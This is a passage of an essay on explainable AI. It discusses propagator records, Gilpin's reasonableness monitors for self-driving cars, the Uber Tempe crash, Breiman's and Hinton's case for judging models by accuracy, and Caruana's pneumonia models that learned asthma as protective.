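The records can also save work. In another example, the program has to assign five tenants to five different floors using clues such as "Miller lives on a higher floor than Cooper". There are 3,125 possible arrangements if those with shared floors are included. The program makes guesses, and when it reaches a contradiction, it uses its records to find the guesses responsible and avoids that combination afterwards. It found the answer after 63 dead ends, whereas a simple search would have examined 582 arrangements.

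Radul and Sussman also admit that a cell can list a source that made no difference, a fault that matters more for accountability. At one point their program gives the barometer's height as 0.30 to 0.30328 metres and lists the shadows, the superintendent and the timed fall as sources. The fall had earlier reduced the upper limit from 0.32 to 0.31839. The superintendent's figure then reduced it to 0.30328, which made the fall irrelevant, but the fall stayed on the list. If the superintendent had spoken before anyone timed the fall, the program would have given the same height without listing the fall, so the list of sources can depend on the order of events.

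Suppose a lender's program had this fault. A refused applicant might read that an old court judgment had counted against her, spend months getting it removed, and then be refused again. She could learn sooner that the judgment made no difference if the lender withdrew it and ran the program again. When Radul and Sussman withdrew the timed fall, the barometer's height stayed the same, and from then on the program left the fall off the list. They add that keeping separate sources for the upper and lower limits would have prevented the error.

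### An insurance refusal that anyone can check

In *Dynamic Application of Problem Solving Strategies*, a thesis that Sussman supervised, Jacobi (2013) applied propagators to a consequential decision, whether an invented health insurer should accept an applicant. The program scores each applicant's risk, accepts anyone below 2, refuses anyone above 3, and looks for more information about the people in between. Danny, one applicant, gets 3 points because his Facebook page shows that he skydives, and 2 because a photograph on Flickr shows that he rides a motorcycle. He gets another 0.25 because the program has no information on whether he climbs rocks, and loses 0.1 because he does not scuba dive. The total is 5.15, so the program refuses him and lists these reasons.

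The underwriter then remembers that a new state law forbids insurers to use Facebook. She withdraws it as a source, and the score drops to 2.15. Because this is between 2 and 3, the program examines Danny's diet. He works at a hot-dog restaurant, so it concludes that he eats there, that he therefore eats hot dogs, and that his diet is unhealthy, which adds 2 points. It also subtracts 0.1 because Danny does not skydive after all, citing a parachuting association as the source. This brings the score to 4.05, and the program refuses him again.

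This second refusal looks unfair, and Danny can use the record to find the step to challenge. He can reply that he brings his own lunch. Under the insurer's rules an unknown diet takes a point off, so if the program had no evidence about what he eats, he would score 1.05 and get his policy. A regulator could object to using, for any applicant, the rule that people who work at a restaurant eat its food. Withdrawing Facebook was also easy, because the program had marked every conclusion that relied on it. If the insurer had trained a neural network partly on Facebook data, it would normally have to train the network again without that data.

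Jacobi openly assumes that other software has already turned Danny's posts and photographs into statements such as "Danny engages in motorcycling". The explanation therefore goes back no further than the word "Flickr". If the photograph showed Danny sitting on a friend's parked motorcycle, the program would have no record of the step that produced the mistake.

### Camera images and learned weights

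All these programs start from data that are already claims a person can doubt, check or withdraw, such as "The fall took 2.9 to 3.1 seconds." One pixel's brightness in a camera image is not a claim about anything in particular, and neither is one weight in the middle of a trained network.

An engineer could keep the same records for a neural network, such as the one that reads handwritten digits. The record for each sum would include the sources of all the numbers added, so by the last layer the record for the "9" score would list every pixel in the image and thousands of weights. The list would be accurate, but nobody could use it to dispute the answer.

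An engineer could instead write the rules for recognising digits by hand, so that each step had a meaning. But when GPT-6 Astra tried this, its rules got far fewer images right than a trained model did. A car that had to recognise pedestrians by written rules would probably do badly too. Gilpin therefore accepts that some parts of a car will stay opaque, and surrounds them with programs that people can follow.

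### Monitors around opaque parts

Gilpin's reasonableness monitor is a program that checks the output of an opaque part of a system against rules and common knowledge, and gives a reason for passing or rejecting it. Suppose a camera system reports "a mailbox crossing the street". The monitor looks up the subject and verb in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, and finds that a mailbox is an object and crossing is a kind of movement. Under one of its rules, only people, animals and vehicles can move by themselves, so it rejects the report and gives that as the reason. If the report is "a mailbox crossing the street in a hurricane", the monitor accepts it, because a hurricane can push objects.

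She wrote 100 such descriptions, half of them unreasonable, and the monitor misclassified 18. Four of these errors came from misreading the sentence, and the other 14 came from ConceptNet. In one case the monitor accepted a hamburger crossing the street because ConceptNet links hamburgers to food and food to animals, which led the monitor to classify a hamburger as an animal. Anyone who reads the monitor's explanation can see which link to remove.

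A version for driving decisions judged all 24 of its test cases correctly. The cases covered every combination of four traffic-light conditions, three manoeuvres, and a pedestrian being present or absent. As Gilpin says, this is not surprising when the rules have so few situations to cover. A script had extracted 221 candidate rules from the Massachusetts driver's handbook, and she kept 90 of them.

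Gilpin also asked 100 people, recruited online, to rate 40 of the monitors' explanations from 1 (not convincing) to 5 (very convincing). The average rating was 3.94. People rated explanations of why something was reasonable slightly higher than explanations of why it was not, but the difference was not statistically significant. Overall, people found the explanations fairly persuasive. A court would care more about whether people could tell a correct explanation from a wrong one and whether the explanations helped them notice errors, but the ratings do not measure either.

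Even a perfect monitor of this kind would catch only reports that make no sense. Gilpin notes that when software writes captions for photographs, its mistakes are often reasonable descriptions of something that is not in the picture. If a camera system misses a pedestrian and reports an empty road, the monitor would not flag the report, because an empty road is consistent with common knowledge. To catch that mistake, the car has to compare the camera's data with another sensor's.

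### Settling disagreements between sensors

Gilpin adds what she calls an explanation synthesizer for this. It collects the monitors' verdicts and reasons and, when they conflict, determines which part of the car to rely on. She modelled the arrangement on human committees, whose members can notice and correct a colleague's bad work. The synthesizer puts the passenger's safety first, then whether the passenger feels safe, then comfort, then efficiency.

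Gilpin programmed only the safety priority. Under her rule, a passenger is safe if the car keeps a steady speed and direction and there is no threatening object. An object is a threat if it is large, moving and near. People can read this rule and argue with it. A parent might ask whether a toddler counts as large. A pedestrian might object that the rule protects her only because hitting her could endanger the passenger. The designers of any self-driving car have to make choices like these, but in a trained network nobody can point to the line of code that contains them.

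### The Uber crash in a simulator

Gilpin tried the synthesizer on the 2018 crash in Tempe, in which an Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road. According to the preliminary accident report, which she quotes, the car was travelling at 43 miles an hour when its radar and laser sensor first registered the woman, about six seconds before impact. At that speed she was roughly 115 metres away. The software kept relabelling her and changing its predictions of where she would go. At 1.3 seconds before impact, when she was about 25 metres away, it determined that the car needed to brake hard. But Uber had disabled emergency braking whenever the computer was driving, to reduce the risk of erratic behaviour, and relied on the safety driver to step in. The system did not alert the driver.

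Gilpin and her colleagues recreated the crash in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and she analysed the logs. The vision monitor rejected the changing labels, because one object cannot be a vehicle, a bicycle and something unknown at once, but the synthesizer kept the fact that the camera had detected something. The laser monitor accepted its sensor's report of a large moving object that the car should avoid, while the monitor for steering and braking flagged no problem with driving straight on. The synthesizer applied the threat rule, gave priority to the laser sensor's report, and recommended that the car "veer and slow down", because it was going too fast to stop suddenly.

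This was more a demonstration than a test. Gilpin knew what had gone wrong before she started. She entered the changing labels herself and altered the laser data by hand because the simulator could not show a person walking with a bicycle. Her program analysed a log after the event rather than driving a car.

It is hard to say whether the synthesizer would have saved the woman. If it had run in the real car and made the same recommendation early enough, the car would have had several seconds to slow down. But its rule counts only nearby objects as threats, and 115 metres may be too far. Uber's own software eventually determined that the car should brake, but a better explanation for that decision would not have helped, because the company kept emergency braking switched off.

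### Tests with inserted errors

Uber disabled the brakes because it feared false alarms, so a monitoring system has to avoid these as well as catch real errors. Gilpin tested her system on both with nuScenes, a public collection of driving data from Boston and Singapore in which every object has a carefully checked label. In each frame, she gave about half the objects a wrong label or changed their size by up to two standard deviations. Her system then had to find these errors among 18,538 labelled objects, and she averaged the results of ten runs.

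When the system reported every warning from every monitor, it judged 85.6% of the objects correctly. Always favouring one chosen part of the car raised this to 88.9%, and the synthesizer's safety rule raised it to 93.5%. The safety rule cut false alarms from 7.1% to 4.8% and missed errors from 7.3% to 1.7%. That still leaves about 890 false alarms and 315 missed errors in each run, and a car could not brake for every one of those alarms.

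The inserted errors may also have been easier to find than real ones. In one example, Gilpin relabelled an adult pedestrian as a traffic cone, and the system flagged it as too tall for a cone. A trained vision system is more likely to confuse things that look alike, such as a cyclist and a person pushing a bicycle. Gilpin wanted to use the real mistakes of leading vision systems, but most of those systems were not open source. She also tested single frames, but the labels in the Uber crash changed over several seconds.

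Gilpin's system also falls short of the faithful account that Sussman's argument requires. Her monitors can explain why nobody should believe the camera's labels, but not why the camera system produced them. In her terms, a monitor gives a justification rather than an explanation. To repair the camera system, an engineer would still have to investigate the trained network, perhaps with methods for explaining such models after training.

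### Combining rules and learning in 2026

Collecting rules by hand was one of the main burdens of building the old expert systems, and language models can now write many of them. *Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them* (2026) describes TypoNet, a system for people who run computer networks and need to trace a fault through many connected devices. A language model writes logical rules about how the devices behave, and a separate logic program applies them. Every answer is a chain of rules that starts from known facts, much like the chain MYCIN displayed. The language model wrote 121 of TypoNet's 128 general rules, and people supplied the other 7.

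In preliminary tests, TypoNet's results were correct 97.4% of the time on held-out data. The general rules came from one network and the specialised rules from another, so the general rules had to work outside the network they came from. A component called the Detractor looks for counterexamples to each rule. It found 214, and the average rule went through 2.8 rounds of attempted refutation. Without the Detractor, accuracy fell to 41%.

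That drop matters for Sussman's argument because the logic program applied its rules just as strictly in the weaker version, and an engineer could have followed every answer from start to finish. Many answers were wrong because the rules were wrong. A readable chain of reasons lets people find such errors, but a person or program still has to look for them. TypoNet also avoids the problem of perception, because the devices in a computer network already have names and written settings.

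In *Making Software Meaningful*, Meng, Namazov and colleagues (2026) propose that programmers supply this kind of meaning from the start. An action such as registering or logging in would have the same name and definition on the user's screen, in the code and in the log of events. If an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks for someone) used actions defined this way, its user could read the log and check it against a written code of conduct. This could make it much easier to establish what the agent did. The approach would not help with camera images, because no programmer can define in advance what each scene contains. A system that interprets images has to learn when a concept applies, as CW-Net does.

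Researchers are also using ideas from truth maintenance to track what language models produce. *AutoResearch* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that carry out research tasks and store each claim with the sets of evidence that would be enough to support it. This resembles the cell that kept several heights with their sources. The system can track whether a claim still has enough support, but it does not store which pieces of evidence conflict, so it has no equivalent of the record that listed the superintendent and the pressure reading as incompatible.

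*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) proves when such records allow a safe correction. Suppose an agent preparing a loan application works out the applicant's income from a payslip, uses that income to calculate what she can afford, and separately checks her address. If the payslip turns out to be wrong, the agent has to redo the income and affordability calculations, along with any results that were already invalid and anything that depends on them. The address check remains valid.

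The proof holds only if the record contains every dependency. This is easier to ensure in a propagator network, because a propagator can use only the cells connected to it, while a language model can draw on anything in the text it receives. If the agent's input included the payslip when it wrote a comment on the applicant's reliability, the wrong income might have influenced the comment without being listed as a source. The lender could then correct the payslip, recalculate everything the record lists as depending on it, and still refuse her because of the old figure.

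## The case for judging systems by performance alone

Propagators and monitors depend on rules that somebody can write down, and for tasks such as reading digits, learned weights do far better. Many researchers would therefore rather check a system's results than ask for its reasons. Put in steps, their case goes roughly like this:

1. Held-out accuracy shows how often a system will be right in future.
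2. A system that is right more often does less harm.
3. The most accurate system is sometimes opaque, so people who insist on an explanation will sometimes get a less accurate system.
4. Therefore insisting on explanations does harm, and in medicine it costs lives.

This case draws on people who were mostly responding to statisticians, linguists and regulators rather than to Sussman. Most of them argue for only part of it.

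### Two cultures of statistics

*Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) divides statisticians into two cultures. By Breiman's estimate, 98% of them assume that a certain kind of process produced their data, such as a weighted sum plus random noise, and then use the data to find the weights. The rest treat the process as unknown and look for any method that predicts new cases well. Breiman belonged to the second group. Clients had paid him for answers that worked during his thirteen years as a consultant, before he joined the statistics department at Berkeley.

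One client, the US Environmental Protection Agency, wanted a cheap way to tell whether a compound contained chlorine. Breiman had measurements of 30,000 compounds whose structure chemists already knew. He built a decision tree from 25,000 of them and tested it on the other 5,000, and it was right about 95% of the time. He also worked on a formula for the agency to predict the next day's ozone level in Los Angeles, using five years of records and keeping two more years for testing. The formula gave too many false alarms, and he considered the project a failure.

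Breiman's complaint about most statisticians is that the readable formulas they favor can give a clear but false picture of the world. Suppose a statistician has 30 measurements and wants a formula that uses only five. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting formulas will predict almost equally well but imply that different factors are the important ones. Breiman calls this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses tell different stories about the same crime.

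Breiman gives the example of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Doctors had recorded 19 facts about each patient. Logistic regression, a standard method that turns a weighted sum into a probability, was wrong about 17.4% of the patients. Judging by its weights, facts 7 and 11 seemed to matter most. Breiman then tried a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote on each case. He gives single trees an A+ for interpretability and forests an F, but the forest was wrong about only 12.3% of the patients.

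To find out what the forest relied on, he shuffled one fact at a time among the patients and measured how much the error rose. It rose most for facts 12 and 17, and a forest that used either one alone was wrong about 14.3% of patients. Doctors who relied on the readable model, logistic regression, would have focused on the wrong facts, 7 and 11. Logistic regression with only those two was wrong about 22.9% of patients, which is worse than predicting that everybody will survive.

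Breiman still sees a role for understanding. He recommends going "for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why", and he says that the goal is accurate information. But the information he wants is about hepatitis, while a refused loan applicant wants information about the lender's model, because the lender used it to refuse her. Breiman's objection gives the lender a good reason to distrust a simple formula, but although the formula may be quite wrong about who repays, the two missed payments are still the true reason for her refusal.

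### Data and language

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira make a similar case for language. They point out that one grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages and is still incomplete, and they advise their colleagues to stop looking for elegant theories and collect more text. Translation programs of the time worked mostly by looking up phrases in enormous tables, and did better than programs with elaborate rules. More data also helped with images. A program that filled gaps in photographs with pieces of others worked poorly with thousands of pictures to choose from and well with millions.

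This claim applies mainly to tasks with plentiful examples. Halevy and colleagues say speech recognition and translation succeeded because people transcribe and translate every day for their own purposes, which produces a vast supply of examples. Where experts have to label examples by hand, the work is slow and expensive, and the experts often disagree. Nobody has a billion examples of a rare tumour or of a kangaroo in front of a car. Halevy and colleagues even warn against abstract categories that have no counterpart in ordinary words, because these are hard to learn and validate. They were arguing for data over theory more than for opaque systems.

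One of the three, Peter Norvig, later responded to the linguist Noam Chomsky. At an MIT symposium in 2011, Chomsky had criticised researchers for calling a model successful when it approximates "unanalyzed data", without asking what the data mean. In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, Norvig replies that success in engineering is "evidence (but not proof)" that a model gets something right about the world. He agrees that nobody can understand a model by reading its billions of numbers one by one, but says people can still learn from it by studying where it succeeds and fails.

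Norvig tests "I before E except after C", a spelling rule that English-speaking children learn at school. The rule is easy to follow, but hardly anyone had checked it. Using counts from a trillion words of text, he finds that "I before E" alone is right 79% of the time, and that adding "except after C" lowers this to 75%, because words such as "science" and "society" break the exception more often than other words obey it.

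Another of Norvig's examples supports the other side. When the US Supreme Court meets, every justice shakes hands with every other justice. The number of handshakes for n justices can be calculated with the formula n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 or looked up in a table with entries from 0 to 9. Both methods give the same answer in every case that can arise at present, so no test on those cases could distinguish them. But if Congress added a tenth justice, the formula would give 45 handshakes, while the table has no entry for ten. Norvig says the formula is more useful in that situation. Someone who knows why the answers are right can work out new ones and can tell in advance which changes will matter.

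### Aspirin, lithium and the two surgeons

Doctors have long used treatments that nobody could explain. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) quotes the philosopher Alex John London, who observed in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have given lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. If doctors may rely on a drug because it works, it seems they may rely on an opaque program for the same reason.

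*Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) calls the comparison misguided, because medicine demands different levels of understanding for different tools. Anyone can take a pill, for example, but only specialists may operate an X-ray machine. This reply is weak because it shows only that the users of a complicated machine need training. A hospital could train its staff to use an opaque program even if nobody could trace how it reached its results.

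The comparison with drugs, however, sets a higher standard than held-out accuracy. In a good drug trial, researchers give the drug to some patients chosen at random and not to others, then count how many in each group recover. A held-out test usually measures only whether a program's answers match those in old records. Finding the same tumours as a panel of radiologists does not show that a program helps patients survive. If people took London's examples as the standard, many programs with excellent test scores would still need to go through trials.

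A drug can produce good results for a century and still have an undetected risk. Around 1980, American researchers linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. They found the link by comparing children who had the syndrome with others who did not, without knowing the mechanism, which supports the case for judging by outcomes. But this method could reveal the risk only after children had fallen ill.

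Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, made the case for performance in a 2020 Twitter post. He asked readers to imagine that they had cancer and could choose either an AI surgeon that cured 90% of patients but could not explain how it worked, or a human surgeon who cured 80%. He then asked whether they wanted the AI surgeon to be illegal.

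Among 1,000 patients, the AI surgeon would cure 900 and the human 800, so banning the AI would leave 100 more people uncured. This directly challenges Sussman's conclusion, since an operation is clearly a consequential decision. But Hinton's question is about a ban, and someone can oppose the ban and still want the AI to explain its decisions. Data Science Central's *Why I agree with Geoff Hinton* reports that he dismissed the need for explainable AI but does not deny that interpretability is important. The patient in his example also knows both cure rates and chooses for herself, whereas a defendant does not choose whether a court uses a risk score in sentencing.

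The case also stipulates the cure rates, which are the hardest thing to find out in real life. Hinton ran into this difficulty in 2016, when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, he now says that he focused too narrowly on image analysis. Radiologists also do other work, which a score for reading images does not measure.

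In *On AI "Black Boxes"*, Dean Ball uses an argument from the physicist Stephen Wolfram to explain why requiring AI to be understandable might make it less accurate. Training keeps whatever works, and engineers who allowed only what people can follow would rule out most of the methods it might find. Ball infers that there is a trade-off between a network's power and its readability, and that laws which expect perfect explanations will not hold up well over time. This argument is about what is likely, and only experiments can show how much accuracy a particular readable model loses. In credit scoring there may be no loss, according to Bruce Hoadley of the scoring company Fair, Isaac, who wrote one of the replies printed with Breiman's paper.

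### When the tests leave people out

Suppose that the tests of the AI surgeon included nobody who had already had an operation in the same place, and that it cures only 20% of such patients because scar tissue confuses it. The human surgeon cures 80% of everybody. If these patients make up a share p of the people who come for surgery, the AI's cure rate is:

0.9 × (1 − p) + 0.2 × p = 0.9 − 0.7p

This falls to 0.8 when p is one seventh, so the human surgeon cures more people overall if more than one patient in seven has had an earlier operation. The original tests could not have shown this, because their result would have been 90% whatever that share was.

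When a smaller share of patients have scar tissue, the average can hide the problem. If 100 patients in 1,000 have it, the AI surgeon cures 20 of them and 810 of the others. Its total of 830 is still better than the human's 800, but the human would have cured 80 of the 100 patients with scar tissue. A hospital that knew about the weakness could send those patients to the human and the rest to the AI, and cure 890 people.

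Those extra 60 cures come from knowing where the system fails. The hospital can learn this without an explanation, by running a test that includes patients with scars. But somebody has to think of including them, and an explanation can help. If the surgeon's designers knew that it navigated by the smooth edges of healthy tissue, they could ask about scars before it operated on anyone who had them.

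The theory behind held-out accuracy has the same limit. Breiman says it assumes only that all the cases come independently from the same unknown source. In another of the printed replies, the British statistician David Cox objected that people often want predictions about conditions quite unlike those in their data, such as what would happen to cancer rates in the United States if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. Cox thought such predictions became more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman quoted this passage in his answer and agreed with it.

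People who rely on performance have ways to deal with change. Hoadley writes that high performance on a test sample does not guarantee high performance later, since the sample usually comes from the current population. His company therefore monitored its models and rebuilt some of its main products every 18 to 24 months. In one case it also had test samples from one, two and three years later, and a model that seemed large enough to have memorised its data still beat a smaller one on all of them. Tests like these are much better evidence than a single held-out score, but a lender has to wait three years for them while it continues to approve and refuse people.

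### Errors that differ in cost

The hepatitis patients also show a flaw in the premise that fewer errors mean less harm. A model that predicts every patient will survive is correct for 79% of them but identifies none who need urgent help. A model that found all 32 of the dying patients but raised fifty false alarms would be correct for only 68%, but most doctors would prefer it.

Defenders of performance can fix this by counting harm instead of errors. Hoadley suggests something similar for fraud detection. A bank's staff may have time to investigate only 0.5% of transactions, so the bank wants the model that saves the most money when it flags that many. Money lost to fraud is easy to add up, but in medicine somebody first has to decide what to count. A post on a BMJ blog describes a hypothetical patient whom chemotherapy would make more comfortable but would not keep alive any longer. An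 algorithm based only on length of life would classify her as ineligible. Even if its predictions were perfectly accurate, she could reasonably object that survival was the wrong outcome to predict.

A test may be too small to reveal rare disasters. If a system makes a catastrophic mistake in one case out of 10,000, a trial with 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance of including no such mistake. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, engineers would need about three million cases without a disaster.

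A rare, bizarre failure matters little for Hinton's surgeon. Over 10,000 operations, its ten-point higher cure rate means 1,000 more cures, and one bizarre death would not change anyone's choice. Such failures matter much more when a single mistake can hurt many people at once, as it could in software that controls a power grid. Engineers cannot wait for enough disasters to estimate the failure rate of such software, so they have to look for the causes of failure inside the system.

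### Hurricanes and proofs

Hurricane forecasting may be the best current example of a consequential task in which people can judge an opaque system by its results. Google DeepMind's model learned from past weather, and its forecasts of storm paths have generally been accurate. A mayor deciding whether to evacuate a town has good reason to look at the model's forecast, even if nobody can explain why it predicts that the storm will turn north.

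This is possible because everybody can see within days where the storm went, and the forecast does not change its path. Other forecasters predict the same storms, so their accuracy can be compared directly. Each season also tests forecasts under current conditions, on storms that no one could have used in training. But the most dangerous kinds of storms are rare, so the record provides the least evidence about the cases in which a mistake would be worst.

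Mathematical proofs are even easier to check. Suppose an opaque model produces a proof of a decades-old conjecture, written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. A small core program in Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Mathematicians still have to make sure that the statement in Lean is the conjecture they meant, but they don't need to know how the model found the proof or how often its other proofs fail.

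This seems to support judging systems by performance, but it also gives Sussman most of what he asks for. A proof is a chain of reasons that any opponent can examine and try to refute, so the model that produced it can stay opaque. In Gilpin's terms, the proof is a complete justification of the theorem, though it doesn't explain what led the model to it.

Few decisions about people come with anything similar. If a lender refuses 1,000 applicants, it will never learn how many would have repaid. If a court keeps a defendant in jail because a program rates him as dangerous, he has no chance to prove the program wrong. In both cases the record contains outcomes for only some of the people, and the program's decisions helped to determine which. A lender could find out more, at some cost, by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, but a court could hardly release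 defendants at random. And no later event shows whether a sentence was fair.

Surgery is an intermediate case. Nobody can find out how a particular patient would have fared with the other surgeon, but a hospital could assign patients to the two surgeons at random and compare the cure rates. Hinton's example is persuasive partly because such a trial is possible.

### Opacity and evidence about the world

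In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan separates understanding a model from using the model to understand something else, such as a disease. She argues that the main obstacle to the second is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it represents, and that people mistakenly blame opacity instead.

Her main case is deep neural networks, but she begins with a model that anyone can follow. The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard to stand for people of two races. If fewer than 30% of a coin's neighbours were of its own kind, he moved it to the nearest empty square, and he continued until no coin had to move. Even with this low threshold, the coins ended up in separate blocks. This showed that a city could become segregated without institutional racism, but not that any city had. To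 show that, researchers needed evidence about why people move house, and they found limited evidence only many years later.

A person can often ignore how a program works inside. Sullivan borrows two short Scheme programs from Abelson and Sussman's textbook. Both compute factorials, such as 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, but one keeps a running product while the other puts off all the multiplying until the end. A climate scientist whose model needs factorials does not need to know which one it uses.

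Sullivan's argument is a useful warning about the loan formula. The formula's weight of −10 for a missed payment is clear, but without evidence that missed payments predict default, the lender learns nothing about borrowers from it. Her argument works less well for a network that predicts illness from thousands of medical records. Researchers have to know what a pattern in the network is before they can look for evidence that it corresponds to a cause of schizophrenia, so they first need to remove at least part of the opacity with a method like Breiman's shuffling.

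She also sets aside explanations that justify a particular decision by showing how the model operates. Those are the ones that Sussman wants.

### One person's case

A doctor treating one patient has to work with an accuracy figure that describes a group. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) discusses when doctors may trust an algorithm whose workings they cannot see. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, the paper argues that even a reliable algorithm's output should rarely be a sufficient reason for a diagnosis or prescription, and that the doctor has to interpret it using what she knows about the patient.

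This is harder with an opaque system. Suppose a program recommends an operation, and the doctor knows that the patient bleeds easily. She should probably follow the advice if the program has already taken the bleeding into account, and overrule it if not. She can't determine which from its 90% record. She could remove the bleeding disorder from the patient's file, rerun the program and see whether the recommendation changes, but only if the file has a field for the disorder.

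*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* argues, against London, that medicine is also a relationship between people, and that opacity deprives patients of answers to important questions about their treatment. Some patients would gladly give up those answers for a chance of a cure that is ten percentage points higher, and it would be hard to tell them they were wrong. The argument is stronger for decisions that people do not choose and that go against them.

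Lee fears that a legal right to explanations would make matters worse for these people. He predicts that companies would train one network to write explanations and another to distinguish them from human ones, pitting the two against each other until the explanations convinced everybody. Decisions would then be very hard to overturn. This is a good reason to demand faithful explanations and refuse merely convincing ones. It would be a reason to demand no explanations only if nobody could tell the two kinds apart.

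An applicant who is refused a loan without reasons has little basis for challenging a lender with a good record, except that equally accurate models can disagree about her, which is known as the Rashomon effect. Two models that are each wrong about 10% of applicants may be wrong about different people, and so disagree about as many as 20% of applicants. If she is one of these, she was refused because the lender happened to install one model instead of the other. The lender can truthfully say that its model is as accurate as any other, but this would also have been true of the model that would have given her the loan.

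## Whether understandable models are less accurate

People who judge AI by its performance expect understandable systems to be less accurate, at least sometimes. Their critics answer that a good accuracy score can hide a dangerous fault that people would notice if they could read the model. A 1990s pneumonia project produced evidence for both claims.

### Asthma and the risk of death

The project's researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks made the best predictions. On one set of patients, the networks had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.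 A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Another program was less accurate than the networks, but it produced rules that people could read. One of these rules startled the researchers because it gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients.

This was true of the patients in the data. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek help sooner. But the new program was supposed to help decide which patients to admit to hospital. If a hospital had sent patients with asthma home because of their low predicted risk, it would have denied them the treatment that made their risk low.

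Testing the model on held-out patients could not reveal the problem, because those patients had received the same care as the patients in the training data. Treating asthma as protective would probably have raised a model's score slightly. The harm would have begun only when doctors followed the model's advice and changed the care that patients received, causing a distribution shift.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had picked up the same pattern, though nobody could see it in the weights. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without the asthma entry. They worried more about patterns they did not know about. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care, which could lead a network to recommend sending them home. The team therefore chose logistic regression to use on patients. It also gave asthma a negative weight, but anyone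 could find that weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

### How to read an additive model

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died. It listed 46 facts about each patient, such as age, temperature and findings from a chest X-ray. They wanted an interpretable model, which is one simple enough in form for a person to follow how it reaches each result, and they used what statisticians call a generalized additive model:

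score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

risk of death = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

Each f is a curve that the training program fits to the data. It gives the number of points to add to the score for each value of one fact. The loan formula is also a sum of this kind, but all its curves are straight lines, so every missed payment adds the same number of points. In an additive model, the first missed payment could add 3 points and the second 12. A reader looks at the curves one at a time. A value raises the risk where its curve is above zero and lowers it where the curve is below zero.

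A baseline score of −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk of death. In the pneumonia model, being under 50 subtracts about 0.27 points, being 86 adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If nothing else affects the score, an 86-year-old with that fever scores −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, a 30% risk. Without the fever, the same patient's risk would be 14%. A 40-year-old with the fever scores −2.2 − 0.27 + 1 = −1.47, a 19% risk. A doctor can do this arithmetic by hand and see which fact matters most for each patient.

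A plain sum cannot express that cancer affects young and old patients differently. Caruana and colleagues therefore let the model add terms for pairs of facts. Each of these terms appears as a coloured map instead of a curve. The final model used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. On the map for age and cancer, the youngest cancer patients have the highest risk, perhaps because they fell ill as children and never recovered.

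The curve for asthma again showed a lower risk. So did the curves for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. The 1990s team had missed the chest pain pattern because its rule-based program happened to produce no rule about it, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The heart rate curve had such an odd shape that Caruana and colleagues went back to the records. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, because staff had entered every normal rate as zero.

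A doctor can repair the asthma curve by deleting it or drawing a new one. The repaired model will probably do worse on the held-out patients, since those with asthma did die at a lower rate. Whether the original model is wrong depends on who uses it. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2022) calls it a good model for a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care. It becomes dangerous when doctors use it to choose that care.

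Caruana and colleagues compared the additive models with others on these patients, and on a much larger task of predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. These are the AUCs:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
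| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

Boosted trees are decision trees that a program builds one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Boosted trees and the random forest are both opaque, yet the additive model with pairs beat both on pneumonia and tied with the boosted trees on returns to hospital. The paper gives no exact score for the old neural networks on these patients, but it reports that they beat logistic regression by about 0.02, which would put them at about 0.86, level with the additive model.

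The second task also shows how a model's size limits understanding. The hospital's data had 3,956 facts about each patient, and the model had more than 4,000 terms, which nobody will read in full. A doctor can still sort the terms for one patient by how much each adds to the risk. For a patient with a 93% predicted chance of returning, the terms at the top of the list were for earlier stays, including 19 in the past year.

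Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the curves as causal, because each curve depends on which other facts the model includes, as do the weights in Lipton's flu formula. For example, the pneumonia records also list wheezing. If a doctor deletes the asthma term and someone retrains the model, the wheezing curve could take on part of the deleted term's effect, so the doctor would need to check the model again.

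### Shortcuts in X-ray images

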